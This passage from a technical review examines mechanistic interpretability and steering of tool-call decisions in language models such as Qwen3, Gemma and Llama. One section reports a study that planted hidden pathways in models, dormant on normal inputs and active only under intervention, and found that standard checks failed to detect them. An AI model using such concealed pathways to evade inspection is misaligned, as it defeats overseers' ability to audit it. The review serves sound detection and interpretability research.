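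This objection mostly concerns negative results. A component may matter even if disabling it has no effect, because backup components can compensate for it. If copying a state into a run produces a call on every prompt, backup components don't invalidate that result, though they do mean that copying other states might have worked too.

Patching a state from a "write" run into a "discuss" run creates a combination of states that no prompt produces. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often push a model's internal states outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also make a patch produce the expected answer through pathways that the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

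Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model out of its normal range. On a task with gendered pronouns, two common measures of how far a patched state lies from natural ones did worse than chance in all four models, because the patches that worked by the wrong route tended to lie closer to natural states.

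Liu and Chen used a better check. They limited each neuron in the later layers to the values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This detected the planted pathways well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when they drove individual neurons to unusual values, but often failed when only the combination of values was unusual.

They then applied the check to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual neurons. The first suspicious cases came from Qwen2.5-7B on a subject-verb agreement task. When an optimiser searched for an effective direction outside the part of the state that held the genuine signal, about 30% of the successes depended on such activity.

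A false route seems unlikely in Gong and colleagues' swap, because it uses no optimiser and copies a state from a real run. They don't report this kind of check, though it needs only ordinary prompts and access to the model.

**The computation may be spread over many components.** *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* found no layer in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B where patching restored the correct answer. The paper acknowledges that its results can't distinguish a distributed computation from a local one that the method missed.

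There is better evidence that the decision to call a tool is distributed across many components. Gong and colleagues used an automated search to select 18 components of Qwen3-8B. Copying their outputs from the "write" run restored the entire score, but random sets of 18 components restored 98% of it, so the result is weak evidence for a small tool-calling circuit. Random sets did somewhat worse in Qwen3-4B, restoring 87%. A stricter test kept everything outside the selected connections in its "discuss" state. Restoring 81% of the score then took 100,000 connections among 1,075 of the model's 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

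Wu and colleagues compared the effects of individual components on tool choice. In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest attention head had three times the effect of the strongest feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, the two were about equal. The summed effect of all attention heads in Qwen3-4B was more than seven times that of all feed-forward blocks, but largely because the model has 32 times as many heads as blocks.

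This is consistent with the result at layer 24, because copying the whole state copies the contributions of all earlier components at that position. Distributed computation is a much bigger problem for claims about a particular head or block than for claims about the whole state at one position.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu argue in *Position* (2026) that interpretability papers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measurement supports a causal conclusion. They list three for activation patching: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. They point out that a large patching effect doesn't test the first two.

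Lin and Liu propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy behind the claim, list its assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one or say what would count against each, and explain how its conclusions change if the assumptions fail. They expect some researchers to object that this is premature or will produce boilerplate. They reply that papers rely on these assumptions whether or not they state them, and that reviewers can tell a real test from a perfunctory checklist.

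Their evidence that the field neglects to disclose assumptions is weaker than their argument for disclosing them. None of the ten papers they examined had a dedicated section on assumptions, but they picked those papers by hand. A second audit found no such section in 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, where one wouldn't appear. Disclosure matters regardless of these counts, because readers need to know the assumptions to judge any causal claim.

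For the layer-24 result, the first assumption is necessary only for claiming that the decision passes through this state and nowhere else, not for claiming that the state is sufficient to produce a call. The second assumption is plausible but untested. The third holds reasonably well for Qwen3 with thinking turned off.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also requires researchers to state which explanations fit their evidence equally well. At layer 24, at least two explanations predict 100% recovery. The copied state might contain a decision to call the tool, or it might contain a refined description of the request ("the user wants something written") that later layers turn into a decision.

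The "review" prompts could help show whether the layer-24 state contains a decision to call a tool or only describes the request. When asked to "review" something, the model calls the tool for submitting reviews but rarely calls write_file. Researchers could copy the layer-24 state from a prompt with the review tool into one with write_file. The model should then call write_file if the state contains a decision, and still answer in text if it describes only the request. Gong and colleagues have all the materials for this experiment but don't report running it.

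## Steering whether a model calls a tool

Copying a state from a "write" run into a "discuss" run requires a matching "write" run, which rarely exists outside an experiment. Steering does not need one, because researchers can apply a single vector, computed in advance from many runs, to any new prompt.

### Averaging the difference between two kinds of run

The usual recipe is the difference of means. For each of their 300 training pairs, Gong and colleagues recorded the states entering layer 24 of Qwen3-8B at the prediction position. They subtracted the "discuss" state from the "write" state and averaged the results:

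v = (1/300) · Σ [h(write, i) − h(discuss, i)]

The steering vector is the average "write" state minus the average "discuss" state, so whatever the paired prompts share cancels out. If all the "write" prompts had been about Python and all the "discuss" prompts about Java, the vector would also encode the programming language.

To steer a new prompt, they replace the state at the same layer and position with

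h′ = h + α · v

and let the remaining layers run as usual. The steering strength α is 1 for adding the vector and −1 for subtracting it. Both interventions flipped the decision on all 200 held-out pairs.

Gong and colleagues also measured how far the vector moves the logit of the call marker. Its mean was 25.11 on "discuss" prompts and 32.28 on "write" prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector raised the first figure to 32.50, and subtracting it lowered the second to 24.80. They express both shifts as shares of the gap:

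sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / 7.17 = 7.39 / 7.17 = 1.03

necessity = (32.28 − 24.80) / 7.17 = 7.48 / 7.17 = 1.04

A score of 0 means that the vector has no effect on the logit, and a score of 1 means that it closes the gap exactly. If the score is slightly above 1, the steered "discuss" prompts end up with a slightly higher call logit than real "write" prompts. A small overshoot is unsurprising, because the vector comes from different prompts from those in the test, and the later layers don't respond to it in strict proportion.

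The flip rates of 100% are more direct evidence than the scores, because the scores average a single logit, while a call requires the marker's logit to be higher than every other token's. Subtracting the vector moves a "write" state to where "discuss" states usually lie, and the calls stop. This shows "necessity" only in a weak sense, because a call might still be possible without this direction.

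Researchers usually compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length to check that its direction matters, not just its size. In Gong and colleagues' tests, random vectors produced calls on at most 0.3% of "discuss" prompts at layers 22, 23 and 25, but on 18.7% at layer 24. The state entering layer 24 is apparently easier to steer towards a call than the states entering the other three layers, though the real vector still produced far more calls there than the random ones did.

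### Adding, removing and clamping

Gong and colleagues call the subtraction "removing" the vector, but other researchers use that word for a different operation. Let v̂ be the vector scaled to length 1, and let p = h · v̂ be the state's projection, which measures how far the state lies along the direction. There are three common interventions:

- Adding: h′ = h + α · v, which shifts p by the same amount for every prompt.
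- Removing, or directional ablation: h′ = h − p · v̂, which sets p to 0.
- Clamping: h′ = h + (c − p) · v̂, which sets p to a chosen value c.

Suppose a model calls a tool whenever p is above 1, and three prompts have these projections:

| Intervention | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −3 | −1 | none |
| Adding 5 | −1 | 2 | 4 | B and C |
| Removing | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
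| Clamping to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | all |

Adding preserves the differences between prompts, so the prompts closest to a call switch first. Removing and clamping erase those differences. In this example, removing also moves all three prompts closer to a call, because it sets their values to zero, which is higher than usual for them.

### Turning the call rate up and down in Qwen3-4B

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) applied all three interventions to one model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it a web search, a calculator and a Python interpreter, with a system prompt that made using them optional. The questions covered obscure facts (from PopQA), school arithmetic, and sorting words or working out dates.

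To build their vector, they computed the log-probability that the answer opens with the call marker for each of a few thousand questions. They ranked the questions by this value and subtracted the average state of the bottom 10% from that of the top 10%, so they didn't need contrastive pairs. They ranked each type of question separately, which prevents the vector from encoding the difference between arithmetic and trivia. The vector can still encode other differences between the top and bottom groups, such as question length. Unlike Gong and colleagues, they added the vector at every token position.

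To choose a layer, they tried each one at strengths from −4 to 4 and recorded the change in the marker's log-probability in nats. (An increase of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.) Below layer 7, even the strongest steering changed the log-probability by less than 2 nats. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 24, where it rose steadily with strength. At layer 22, the log-probability varied by 37 nats across the full range of strengths, a factor of about 10^16 in probability. Strengths between −2 and 2 accounted for about 80% of that change in nats. Later layers responded strongly but erratically. At layer 27, a strength of −2 lowered the log-probability by 11.6 nats, but −4 lowered it by only 3.9.

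Chen and colleagues conclude that the model computes the decision in the middle-to-late layers. The sweep is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it used a different vector at each layer. In the early layers, little information from the question has reached the last token, so the vector between the two groups' average states is short. Steering with a short vector would have little effect even if the layer were sensitive.

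When steered at layer 22, Qwen3-4B called a tool on none of the questions at strength −2 and on 82% at strength 2, compared with 7% without steering. The calls at strength 2 mostly went to the right tool: search for all the calls on PopQA questions, the calculator for 99% of those on arithmetic, and Python for 90% of those on the sorting and date problems. With only one tool available, call rates reached 79 to 100% at strength 3, depending on the tool. But at that strength, the model began to make malformed calls to the tool it already called most often.

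The same method also controlled tool-call rates in four other models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss. The Qwen3-4B vector also worked on tools that Chen and colleagues hadn't used to build it.

The clamping results are harder to interpret. The table shows the share of 150 mixed questions on which Qwen3-4B and a Gemma 4 model called a tool. The clamped values are in standard deviations (σ) from each model's average projection.

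| Intervention | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 37% |
| Clamped to −2σ | 1% | 1% |
| Clamped to the average | 3% | 61% |
| Clamped to +2σ | 11% | 100% |
| Clamped to +3σ | 16% | 100% |
| Direction removed | 11% | 90% |

Removing the direction *increased* tool calls in both models. Removal sets the projection onto the direction to zero. The average projection is negative in both models, so this is the same as clamping it to 2.1σ above average in Qwen3-4B and 1.3σ above average in Gemma.

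Clamping gave complete control of Gemma but raised Qwen3-4B's call rate to only 16%, compared with 82% for adding the vector. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding works better because it preserves the differences between questions. Alternatively, the clamps may not have pushed as far. The vector's length is the distance between the top and bottom tenths of the questions. If projections followed a bell curve and matched the ranking perfectly, that distance would be about 3.5σ, so adding the vector at strength 2 would shift projections by about 7σ. The real shift is probably smaller, but it could easily exceed the largest clamp. Clamping to higher values would show which explanation is right.

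Chen and colleagues also tested whether removing the direction affects the model's ability to identify which questions need a search. Before removal, Gemma searched on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of those about popular ones. After removal, the rates were 99% and 97%. Chen and colleagues conclude that this direction carries the signal distinguishing known from unknown answers. But any intervention that pushes both rates close to 100% narrows the gap between them. A better test would be to clamp the projection onto this direction at a value that gives an overall call rate of around 50%, and check whether the gap remains.

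### Steering at section headings

A month earlier, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, steered five Mistral and Llama models midway through their answers. Their prompt told the model to start every step with a heading, such as "### Reasoning", "### Code", "### Search" or "### AskUser". The model predicts the next word from its state at the "###" token, so this token plays the same role as the prediction position at the end of a prompt.

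For each tool, they took the average state at the reasoning headings and subtracted the average state at that tool's headings, using 20 worked examples that GPT-4o had written. Adding this vector should therefore *reduce* tool calls. They added it only at "###" tokens, with a strength of 1, and in a separate test they removed its direction instead. The tasks included maths problems, for which the models could run code, and questions about current facts ("Time"), for which they could search the web. The arrows show the effect of adding the vector:

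| Model | Maths: calls per problem | Maths: accuracy | Time: calls per question | Time: accuracy | Time: accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3% → 11.8% | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49% → 39% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56% → 45% | 44% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0% → 43.5% | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59% → 47% | 45% |
| Mistral-Small | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62% → 49% | 51% |
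| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5% → 63.2% | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63% → 49% | 48% |

On maths tasks, the vector eliminated 77 to 92% of tool calls. Four models lost only 1.5 to 4.3 points of accuracy, so most of their calls had contributed little, but Mistral-Small lost more than ten points.

On questions about current facts, every model's accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models searching less, but that explanation seems incomplete because Mistral-Nemo searched as often as before and still lost 12 points. Removing the direction made all five models search more, yet accuracy fell by about as much. Both interventions probably damage something besides the decision to search, perhaps how the models word their queries or use the results.

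The vector also does not cleanly separate reasoning from tool use. Most states at tool headings point away from it, but to widely varying degrees and in two clusters, while states at reasoning headings are almost at right angles to it. Judging by these angles, removing the direction should make a tool state more like a reasoning state and so reduce calls, but it increased them in every model. Chen and colleagues do not explain this, though they note that they measured the angles in unsteered runs, whereas steering one step changes all the steps after it.

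They suspect that the irregularity arises because tools exist only in the prompt and not in the model's weights. As further evidence, they report that the vectors for code, search and asking the user have little in common. For each pair of vectors, they compared the 10% of dimensions with the largest values. Of the dimensions on at least one of the two lists, 11 to 23% were on both. For two random lists of that length, the figure would be about 5%, so the vectors share more than chance would predict. Some similarity is built in, since every vector starts from an average over reasoning headings. These figures don't show whether the tools share a common call direction.

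The study gives a practical reason to steer with the difference of means instead of a probe's weights. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe distinguished code headings from reasoning headings perfectly. But when Chen and colleagues steered with its weights, scaled to the same length as the difference of means, the model still made 1.24 tool calls per maths problem, compared with 0.24 when they used the difference of means.

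### Using a probe to decide when to steer

A fixed vector pushes every prompt the same way, whether or not it needs a tool. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, address this with a gate, a rule that uses a probe to decide whether and in which direction to steer. If p is the probe's estimate that the prompt needs a tool, and τ is a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the method (short for Activation Steering Adapter) does the following once, at the last token of the prompt:

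- If p > τ, it adds the steering vector.
- If p < 1 − τ, it subtracts the vector.
- Otherwise, it leaves the state unchanged.

The steering vector combines a general direction with one for the prompt's domain (maths, code, search or translation), which a second classifier selects.

Wang and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small and older member of the Qwen family. A probe at layer 18 separated prompts that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.9996, but the model called a tool on only 11% of the prompts that needed one. They measured recall (the share of prompts needing a tool that led to a call), the false-positive rate (the share of prompts not needing a tool that led to a call), precision (the share of calls that were needed), and F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

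| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Steering without the gate | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| ASA | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The gate barely affects recall but reduces false positives by 90%. The evidence for the domain vectors is weaker. Using the general direction alone gave an F1 of 0.54, and deliberately using the wrong domain's vector gave 0.55, though both produced more false positives than the full method. The rates correspond to only 96 test prompts of each kind, so small differences mean little.

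Even with ASA, the model made no call on about 65% of the prompts that needed one, and the share of calls that named a valid tool fell from 96% to 74%. With a nearly perfect probe, it would be simpler to insert the call marker into the answer whenever the probe fires, much as Cheng and colleagues forced calls. That would bring recall close to 100%, though the model might not complete all those calls sensibly. Steering also can't supply a missing skill. A model with 0.5 billion parameters never called a tool, with or without steering.

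In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) gated their steering, with one gate for unnecessary calls and one for missing calls. Without a gate, steering Qwen3-14B against tool calls reduced the rate at which it called nonexistent tools from 42% to 2%, but also reduced its rate of correct calls on prompts that required a tool from 77% to 58%. With the gates, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6% on average across six Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models, and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%.

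Ke and colleagues also swapped out each part of the method in Qwen3-4B:

| Setting | Unnecessary calls | Correct calls when required |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Real direction, shuffled gate | 24.3% | 71.1% |
| Random direction, real gate | 5.6% | 80.0% |
| Real direction, real gate | 3.4% | 91.1% |

With the right gate, even steering in a random direction stopped most unnecessary calls. The choice of direction mattered more for producing calls that the model would otherwise have missed.

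### More calls, fewer calls or better answers

Whether steering succeeds depends on the goal. Gong and colleagues wanted to show that a state controls the call decision, and flipping the first token is enough to show that. Someone running an agent wants the model to call a tool when it helps and not otherwise.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate these goals with signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. If H is the recall and FA the false-positive rate, then

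sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion: c = −½ · [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Sensitivity measures how well the model's calls track the need for a tool. The criterion measures its general reluctance to call.

Under these formulas, the unsteered model in Wang and colleagues' results had a sensitivity of −0.15 and a criterion of 1.13, so it rarely called a tool, and the calls it made were no better than random. Steering without the gate lowered the criterion to 0.17, but sensitivity was −0.35, which is close to zero for such a small test. ASA, which includes the gate, raised sensitivity to 1.25 with a criterion of 1.00. The steering vector made the model more likely to call a tool, and the probe told the prompts apart.

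Dong and colleagues found that steering mostly changes how readily a model calls a tool (its criterion), with little effect on how well it distinguishes cases that need a call from those that don't (its sensitivity). They steered five models towards acting and tested them on 600 examples from the When2Call benchmark, half of which require a tool call. Mistral-Small's call rate rose from 37% to 55%, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Across the five models, the change in accuracy ranged from −3.8 to +0.5 points. Sensitivity stayed stable partly because they considered only steering strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value.

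On five benchmarks, steering models towards calling a tool reduced balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When Dong and colleagues chose the sign and strength of steering using fifty labelled examples from each benchmark, it fell in only one. So steering can correct a model that calls tools too rarely or too often, provided someone first finds out which it does.

They also tried the much simpler method of adding a constant to the answer token's logit on benchmarks where that token is fixed. This did as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases. It is an obvious alternative to steering for tool calls too, since the call marker is a single token.

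The best evidence that steering can do more than add a constant bonus to the marker's log-probability comes from Qwen3-4B. Without steering, that log-probability was nearly the same for questions about popular and obscure subjects, so a constant bonus should produce new calls about equally often on both. But when Chen and colleagues added their vector, the new calls were concentrated on obscure subjects, where the model is least likely to know the answer. Comparing the vector directly with a bonus that produces the same number of calls would make this argument much stronger.

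Call counts alone can also be misleading. In one test, Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write its actions in JSON, a structured text format, instead of under headings. A vector built from JSON examples reduced its calls by 73%, but accuracy fell from 33% to 1% because much of the output was malformed.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem that occurs after the tool has returned a result. Steering three models with the average difference between their internal states after corrupted results and after correct ones generally made them less likely to accept the tool's results. Accuracy improved little, and at the strongest setting all three models lost accuracy even when the results were correct.

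The most informative measure for an agent in use is therefore how many more questions it answers correctly for a given number of extra calls. With live web search, the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 29% to 56%, or 27 more correct answers per 100 questions, using about 110 searches. The questions came from the 10% of PopQA with the least popular subjects, where searching helps most, so the gain would probably be smaller for more familiar subjects.

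## How the tendency to call a tool is built up and held back

Gong and colleagues' steering vector controls whether the model calls the tool. The vector is an average difference between "write" and "discuss" states, which could arise in two ways. "Write" requests might add a signal to call the tool, or the prompt might incline the model to call it by default and "discuss" requests might suppress that inclination. The vector would look the same either way, but Gong and colleagues argue that it mostly reflects suppression.

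### What the prompt contributes

To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need requests that ask for neither action nor analysis. Gong and colleagues used "consider", "handle", "process", "take" and "use" as neutral verbs. On 200 held-out tasks, the average probability of the call marker was 0.8486 for neutral requests and 0.0038 for "discuss" requests. So the model usually calls the tool unless the request discourages it.

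They then took apart the system text, which consists of role instructions, a description of the tool, and a template showing how to write a call:

| Contents of the system text | Neutral requests | "Discuss" requests |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description, template | 0.8486 | 0.0038 |
| Role instructions, tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Role instructions, template | 0.9521 | 0.4108 |
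| Role instructions, template, filler as long as the tool description | 0.7311 | 0.1553 |
| Template only | 1.0000 | 0.9952 |

The template creates the tendency to call a tool. With the template alone, Qwen3-8B opens a call even when the user asks for a discussion and the prompt describes no tool it could use. The effect may be fairly mundane, since the template contains the call marker and instructions for where to put it.

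The tool description mainly makes the model more selective about calling the tool. Adding it lowers the call probability on "discuss" requests from 0.41 to 0.004, and the extra length accounts for only part of that drop. Whether the model makes a call seems to depend on how well the request matches what the tool does. When the only tool submitted reviews, "write" requests led to a call in 34% of prompts, compared with 100% when the tool was write_file.

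How strong the default looks depends on which prompts count as neutral, since verbs like "handle" and "process" arguably imply a request to act. In a separate set of 300 tasks, the model made calls on 87% of prompts with a neutral verb but on only 32% of prompts that gave the task without a verb. "Write" verbs raised the rate to 100%, and "discuss" verbs lowered it to 0%. Relative to the prompts without a verb, requests to act therefore raise the call rate more than requests to discuss lower it, as the call-signal account predicts.

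The default of calling a tool also requires a task. Qwen3-8B made no call in response to an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question, though Gong and colleagues tried each only once. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil-first model that was less selective. One checkpoint called a tool in response to 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none. In one case, it searched Wikipedia for "hi".

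Tools in the prompt can also affect text answers. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), adding a related but unnecessary tool reduced the share of questions answered by six models from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Call rates alone therefore understate how much a tool description affects a model.

### Where the difference builds up

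The gap between paired states along v̂, the steering vector scaled to length 1, grows mostly in layers 20 to 23. Gong and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks supply 77.7% of the growth in those layers and attention heads supply 22.3%. The feed-forward block in layer 23 makes the largest single contribution, 22.5 out of a total gap of about 60.

To test whether these blocks matter for the decision, they swapped the outputs of all four feed-forward blocks at the prediction position between the paired runs. They then restored either the state's original projection onto v̂ or everything except that projection:

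| Intervention | Calls on "write" prompts | Calls on "discuss" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% |
| Feed-forward outputs swapped | 93% | 95% |
| Swapped, projection restored | 100% | 0% |
| Swapped, everything else restored | 58% | 99.5% |

Replacing the feed-forward outputs on "discuss" prompts with those from "write" runs makes the model call a tool on nearly all of these prompts. Resetting a single number, the projection onto the direction Gong and colleagues identified, undoes this effect, so the feed-forward blocks influence the decision largely through that direction.

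The reverse swap barely lowers the call rate, which is surprising if these blocks hold the call back. With feed-forward outputs from "discuss" runs, 93% of "write" prompts still lead to a call, even though the swap shrinks the gap from 60 to 16 and so moves the states about three quarters of the way to their "discuss" counterparts. Apparently the model calls the tool unless its state moves almost all the way. That fits the idea that calling is the default, but it also means these four blocks can't suppress the call on their own. The rest of the state matters too, because the call rate drops to 58% at the same projection when the other components return to their "write" values.

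A more direct test would measure where neutral prompts lie along the direction. If "discuss" requests suppress a default, neutral states should be close to "write" states. Gong and colleagues report call probabilities for neutral prompts but not this measurement.

### Splitting the feed-forward blocks into features

A feed-forward block's output is a vector of thousands of numbers, and its individual neurons are often hard to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed a way to break such a block's work into simpler parts. A transcoder is a second, much wider network that learns to imitate the block:

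z = ReLU(W · x + b)

output ≈ D · z + c

Here x is the block's input. Each entry of z is one feature's activation, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is the direction that a feature adds to the output, in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the squared error of the imitation plus a penalty on the activations, so only a few features are active on any token. Researchers label a feature from the texts that activate it most and the words its direction promotes. Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 randomly chosen features this way.

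For Qwen3-8B, Gong and colleagues used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes these transcoders and reports a feature in Qwen3-14B that represents "accountant" and helps the model choose "an" over "a" before it writes the noun.

Gong and colleagues scored each feature f in layers 20 to 23 by its contribution to the gap:

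κ(f) = [a(f, write) − a(f, discuss)] · (d(f) · v̂)

where a is the feature's average activation on each kind of prompt and d(f) is its direction. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on "write" prompts and 10 on "discuss" prompts, and each unit of activation moves the state by −0.5 along v̂. Its score is (2 − 10) · (−0.5) = 4. It widens the gap by pushing "discuss" states away from a call. A feature that is more active on "write" prompts and pushes towards a call also gets a positive score, so κ alone doesn't distinguish suppression from promotion.

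Gong and colleagues therefore added up the absolute scores separately for features that are more active on each kind of prompt:

| Layer | More active on "discuss" | More active on "write" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 21 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| 22 | 1.85 | 1.33 |
| 23 | 5.98 | 1.43 |

Across the four layers, features that are more active on "discuss" prompts account for two thirds of the total. The most influential group contains 115 features that Gong and colleagues associate with analysis and with not needing to act. Of these, 102 are more active on "discuss" prompts and reduce the tendency to call a tool. One such feature, in layer 23, promotes words like "nowhere", "none" and "nothing", and is most active on prompts containing "discuss" and "explore".

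To check that these features affect behaviour, Gong and colleagues removed the contributions of the five strongest suppressing ones. The call rate on "discuss" prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they instead removed randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers, the rate was 2.5%. This is good evidence that the five features suppress calls. But removing them closed only 8.8% of the gap, and the model still answered about three quarters of the prompts in text.

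The transcoders also seem to miss much of what the blocks do. In layer 23, the absolute scores of all features add up to 7.4, while the block contributes 22.5 to the gap. Unless the two figures use different scales, the features account for at most a third of the block's contribution, and the rest is in the transcoder's error. The two-to-one ratio may not hold for that missing part. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that a transcoder can predict a block's output accurately without using the same mechanism. The removal experiment partly addresses this concern because it changes the real model's output, but it covers only five features.

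### From the state to the call marker

The remaining layers have to turn the state entering layer 24 into a high logit for the call marker. Gong and colleagues used direct logit attribution to look for the components responsible. This method multiplies a component's output by the marker's row in the output matrix. The result is how much the component directly adds to the marker's logit, ignoring any effect through later layers.

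Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the format template and less to the role instructions on "write" prompts than on "discuss" prompts, although both texts are the same in each pair. The strongest head adds an average of 24.6 to the marker's logit on "write" prompts and 11.1 on "discuss" prompts. Adding the steering vector at layer 24 raises the head's contribution on "discuss" prompts to 24.4 without any change to the prompt, so the state at layer 24 controls how much this head contributes.

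These heads have surprisingly little influence on their own. Copying the strongest head's output from the "write" run raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 3.6% to 8.5%, and doing the same with another head in that layer slightly lowered it. A head in layer 25 adds almost nothing directly to the marker's logit, yet copying its output raised the call rate to 40.4%. This head must act through later components, and direct logit attribution doesn't measure such indirect effects.

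In layer 34, Gong and colleagues found a feature that responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions and directly promotes the call marker. Its average activation is 124 on "write" prompts and 68 on "discuss" prompts. Setting it to its "write" value on "discuss" prompts produced calls 37.0% of the time, nearly as often as copying the whole feed-forward block (41.0%), while the same change to an unrelated feature produced calls 6.5% of the time. Because the feature's effect on the marker is direct, raising it is much like adding to the marker's logit, so this result helps explain how the model expresses the decision to call a tool but not how it makes that decision.

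The step before suppression is the least understood. Something must compare the verb with the tool description and activate the suppressing features when the two don't match. Gong and colleagues say they haven't traced this computation. They also caution that requests without an explicit verb may reach the same state by a different route.

### An offset towards calling

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) address the problem that models often call tools when they shouldn't. They tested six models on When2Call, a benchmark that Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built to test whether models choose correctly between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and admitting that the available tools can't help. Qwen3.5-4B was right on 96% of the questions that required a call but only 38% of those where it should have asked for missing information.

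Shi and colleagues analysed hidden states with sparse autoencoders. These resemble transcoders, but they reconstruct their own input instead of predicting a block's output:

z = TopK(W · (h − b))

h ≈ D · z + b

TopK keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. For Qwen3.5-4B, the autoencoder represents a hidden state of 2,560 numbers using at most 80 of 20,480 features.

They recorded the state at the prediction position and selected features that were more active before calls, and others that were more active before requests for information. For each prompt they computed a margin m, the average activation of the call features minus that of the no-call features, and fitted

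p(call) = σ(β · m + β₀)

In Qwen3.5-4B, β is about 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1, so the model calls a tool with 89% probability at m = 0. If the decision depended only on which set of features was more active, β₀ would be zero and that probability would be 50%. The probability drops to 50% only at m = −β₀/β = −0.53, where the no-call features are clearly more active. Shi and colleagues call β₀ an intrinsic bias, an offset towards calling that doesn't depend on feature activity.

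To cancel the offset, they look for a shift δ that satisfies

β · (m + δ) + β₀ = β · m

which gives δ = −β₀/β, or −0.53 for this model. They turn this into a steering vector by subtracting the directions of call features and adding those of no-call features, scaled so that the margin should fall by 0.53. This is a closed-form correction: the fit determines the steering strength, so there is no need to try several. They add the vector to the hidden states throughout the answer.

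| Model | No-call accuracy | Call accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.8% → 51.1% | 96.0% → 91.8% | 69.8% → 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.6% → 54.6% | 96.5% → 91.7% | 69.9% → 75.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.3% → 9.4% | 98.6% → 89.8% | 55.2% → 53.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% → 5.6% | 99.2% → 99.2% | 57.1% → 57.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.7% → 45.9% | 91.7% → 86.7% | 66.0% → 68.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 41.7% → 45.8% | 92.0% → 89.9% | 69.3% → 70.1% |

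No-call accuracy rose by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, though in Gemma 3 1B the lost calls outweighed the gain. A one-sentence prompt instruction to ask when details are missing raised no-call accuracy far more, by 14 to 54 points, but reduced call accuracy by 28 to 56 points in every model except Gemma 3 1B.

The correction makes models less likely to call tools, but it does not help them distinguish questions that need a call from those that don't. If every wrong answer to a no-call question counts as a call, which is nearly true for Qwen3.5-4B, the signal-detection formulas that Dong and colleagues used give this model a sensitivity of 1.44 before the correction and 1.42 after it. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures are 1.49 and 1.50. Accuracy improves because these models called tools too often before the correction.

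The autoencoder also adds little to the steering. On 100 questions from another benchmark, ACEBench, the correction averaged 83.75% accuracy across four models, compared with 82.75% for an ordinary difference-of-means vector.

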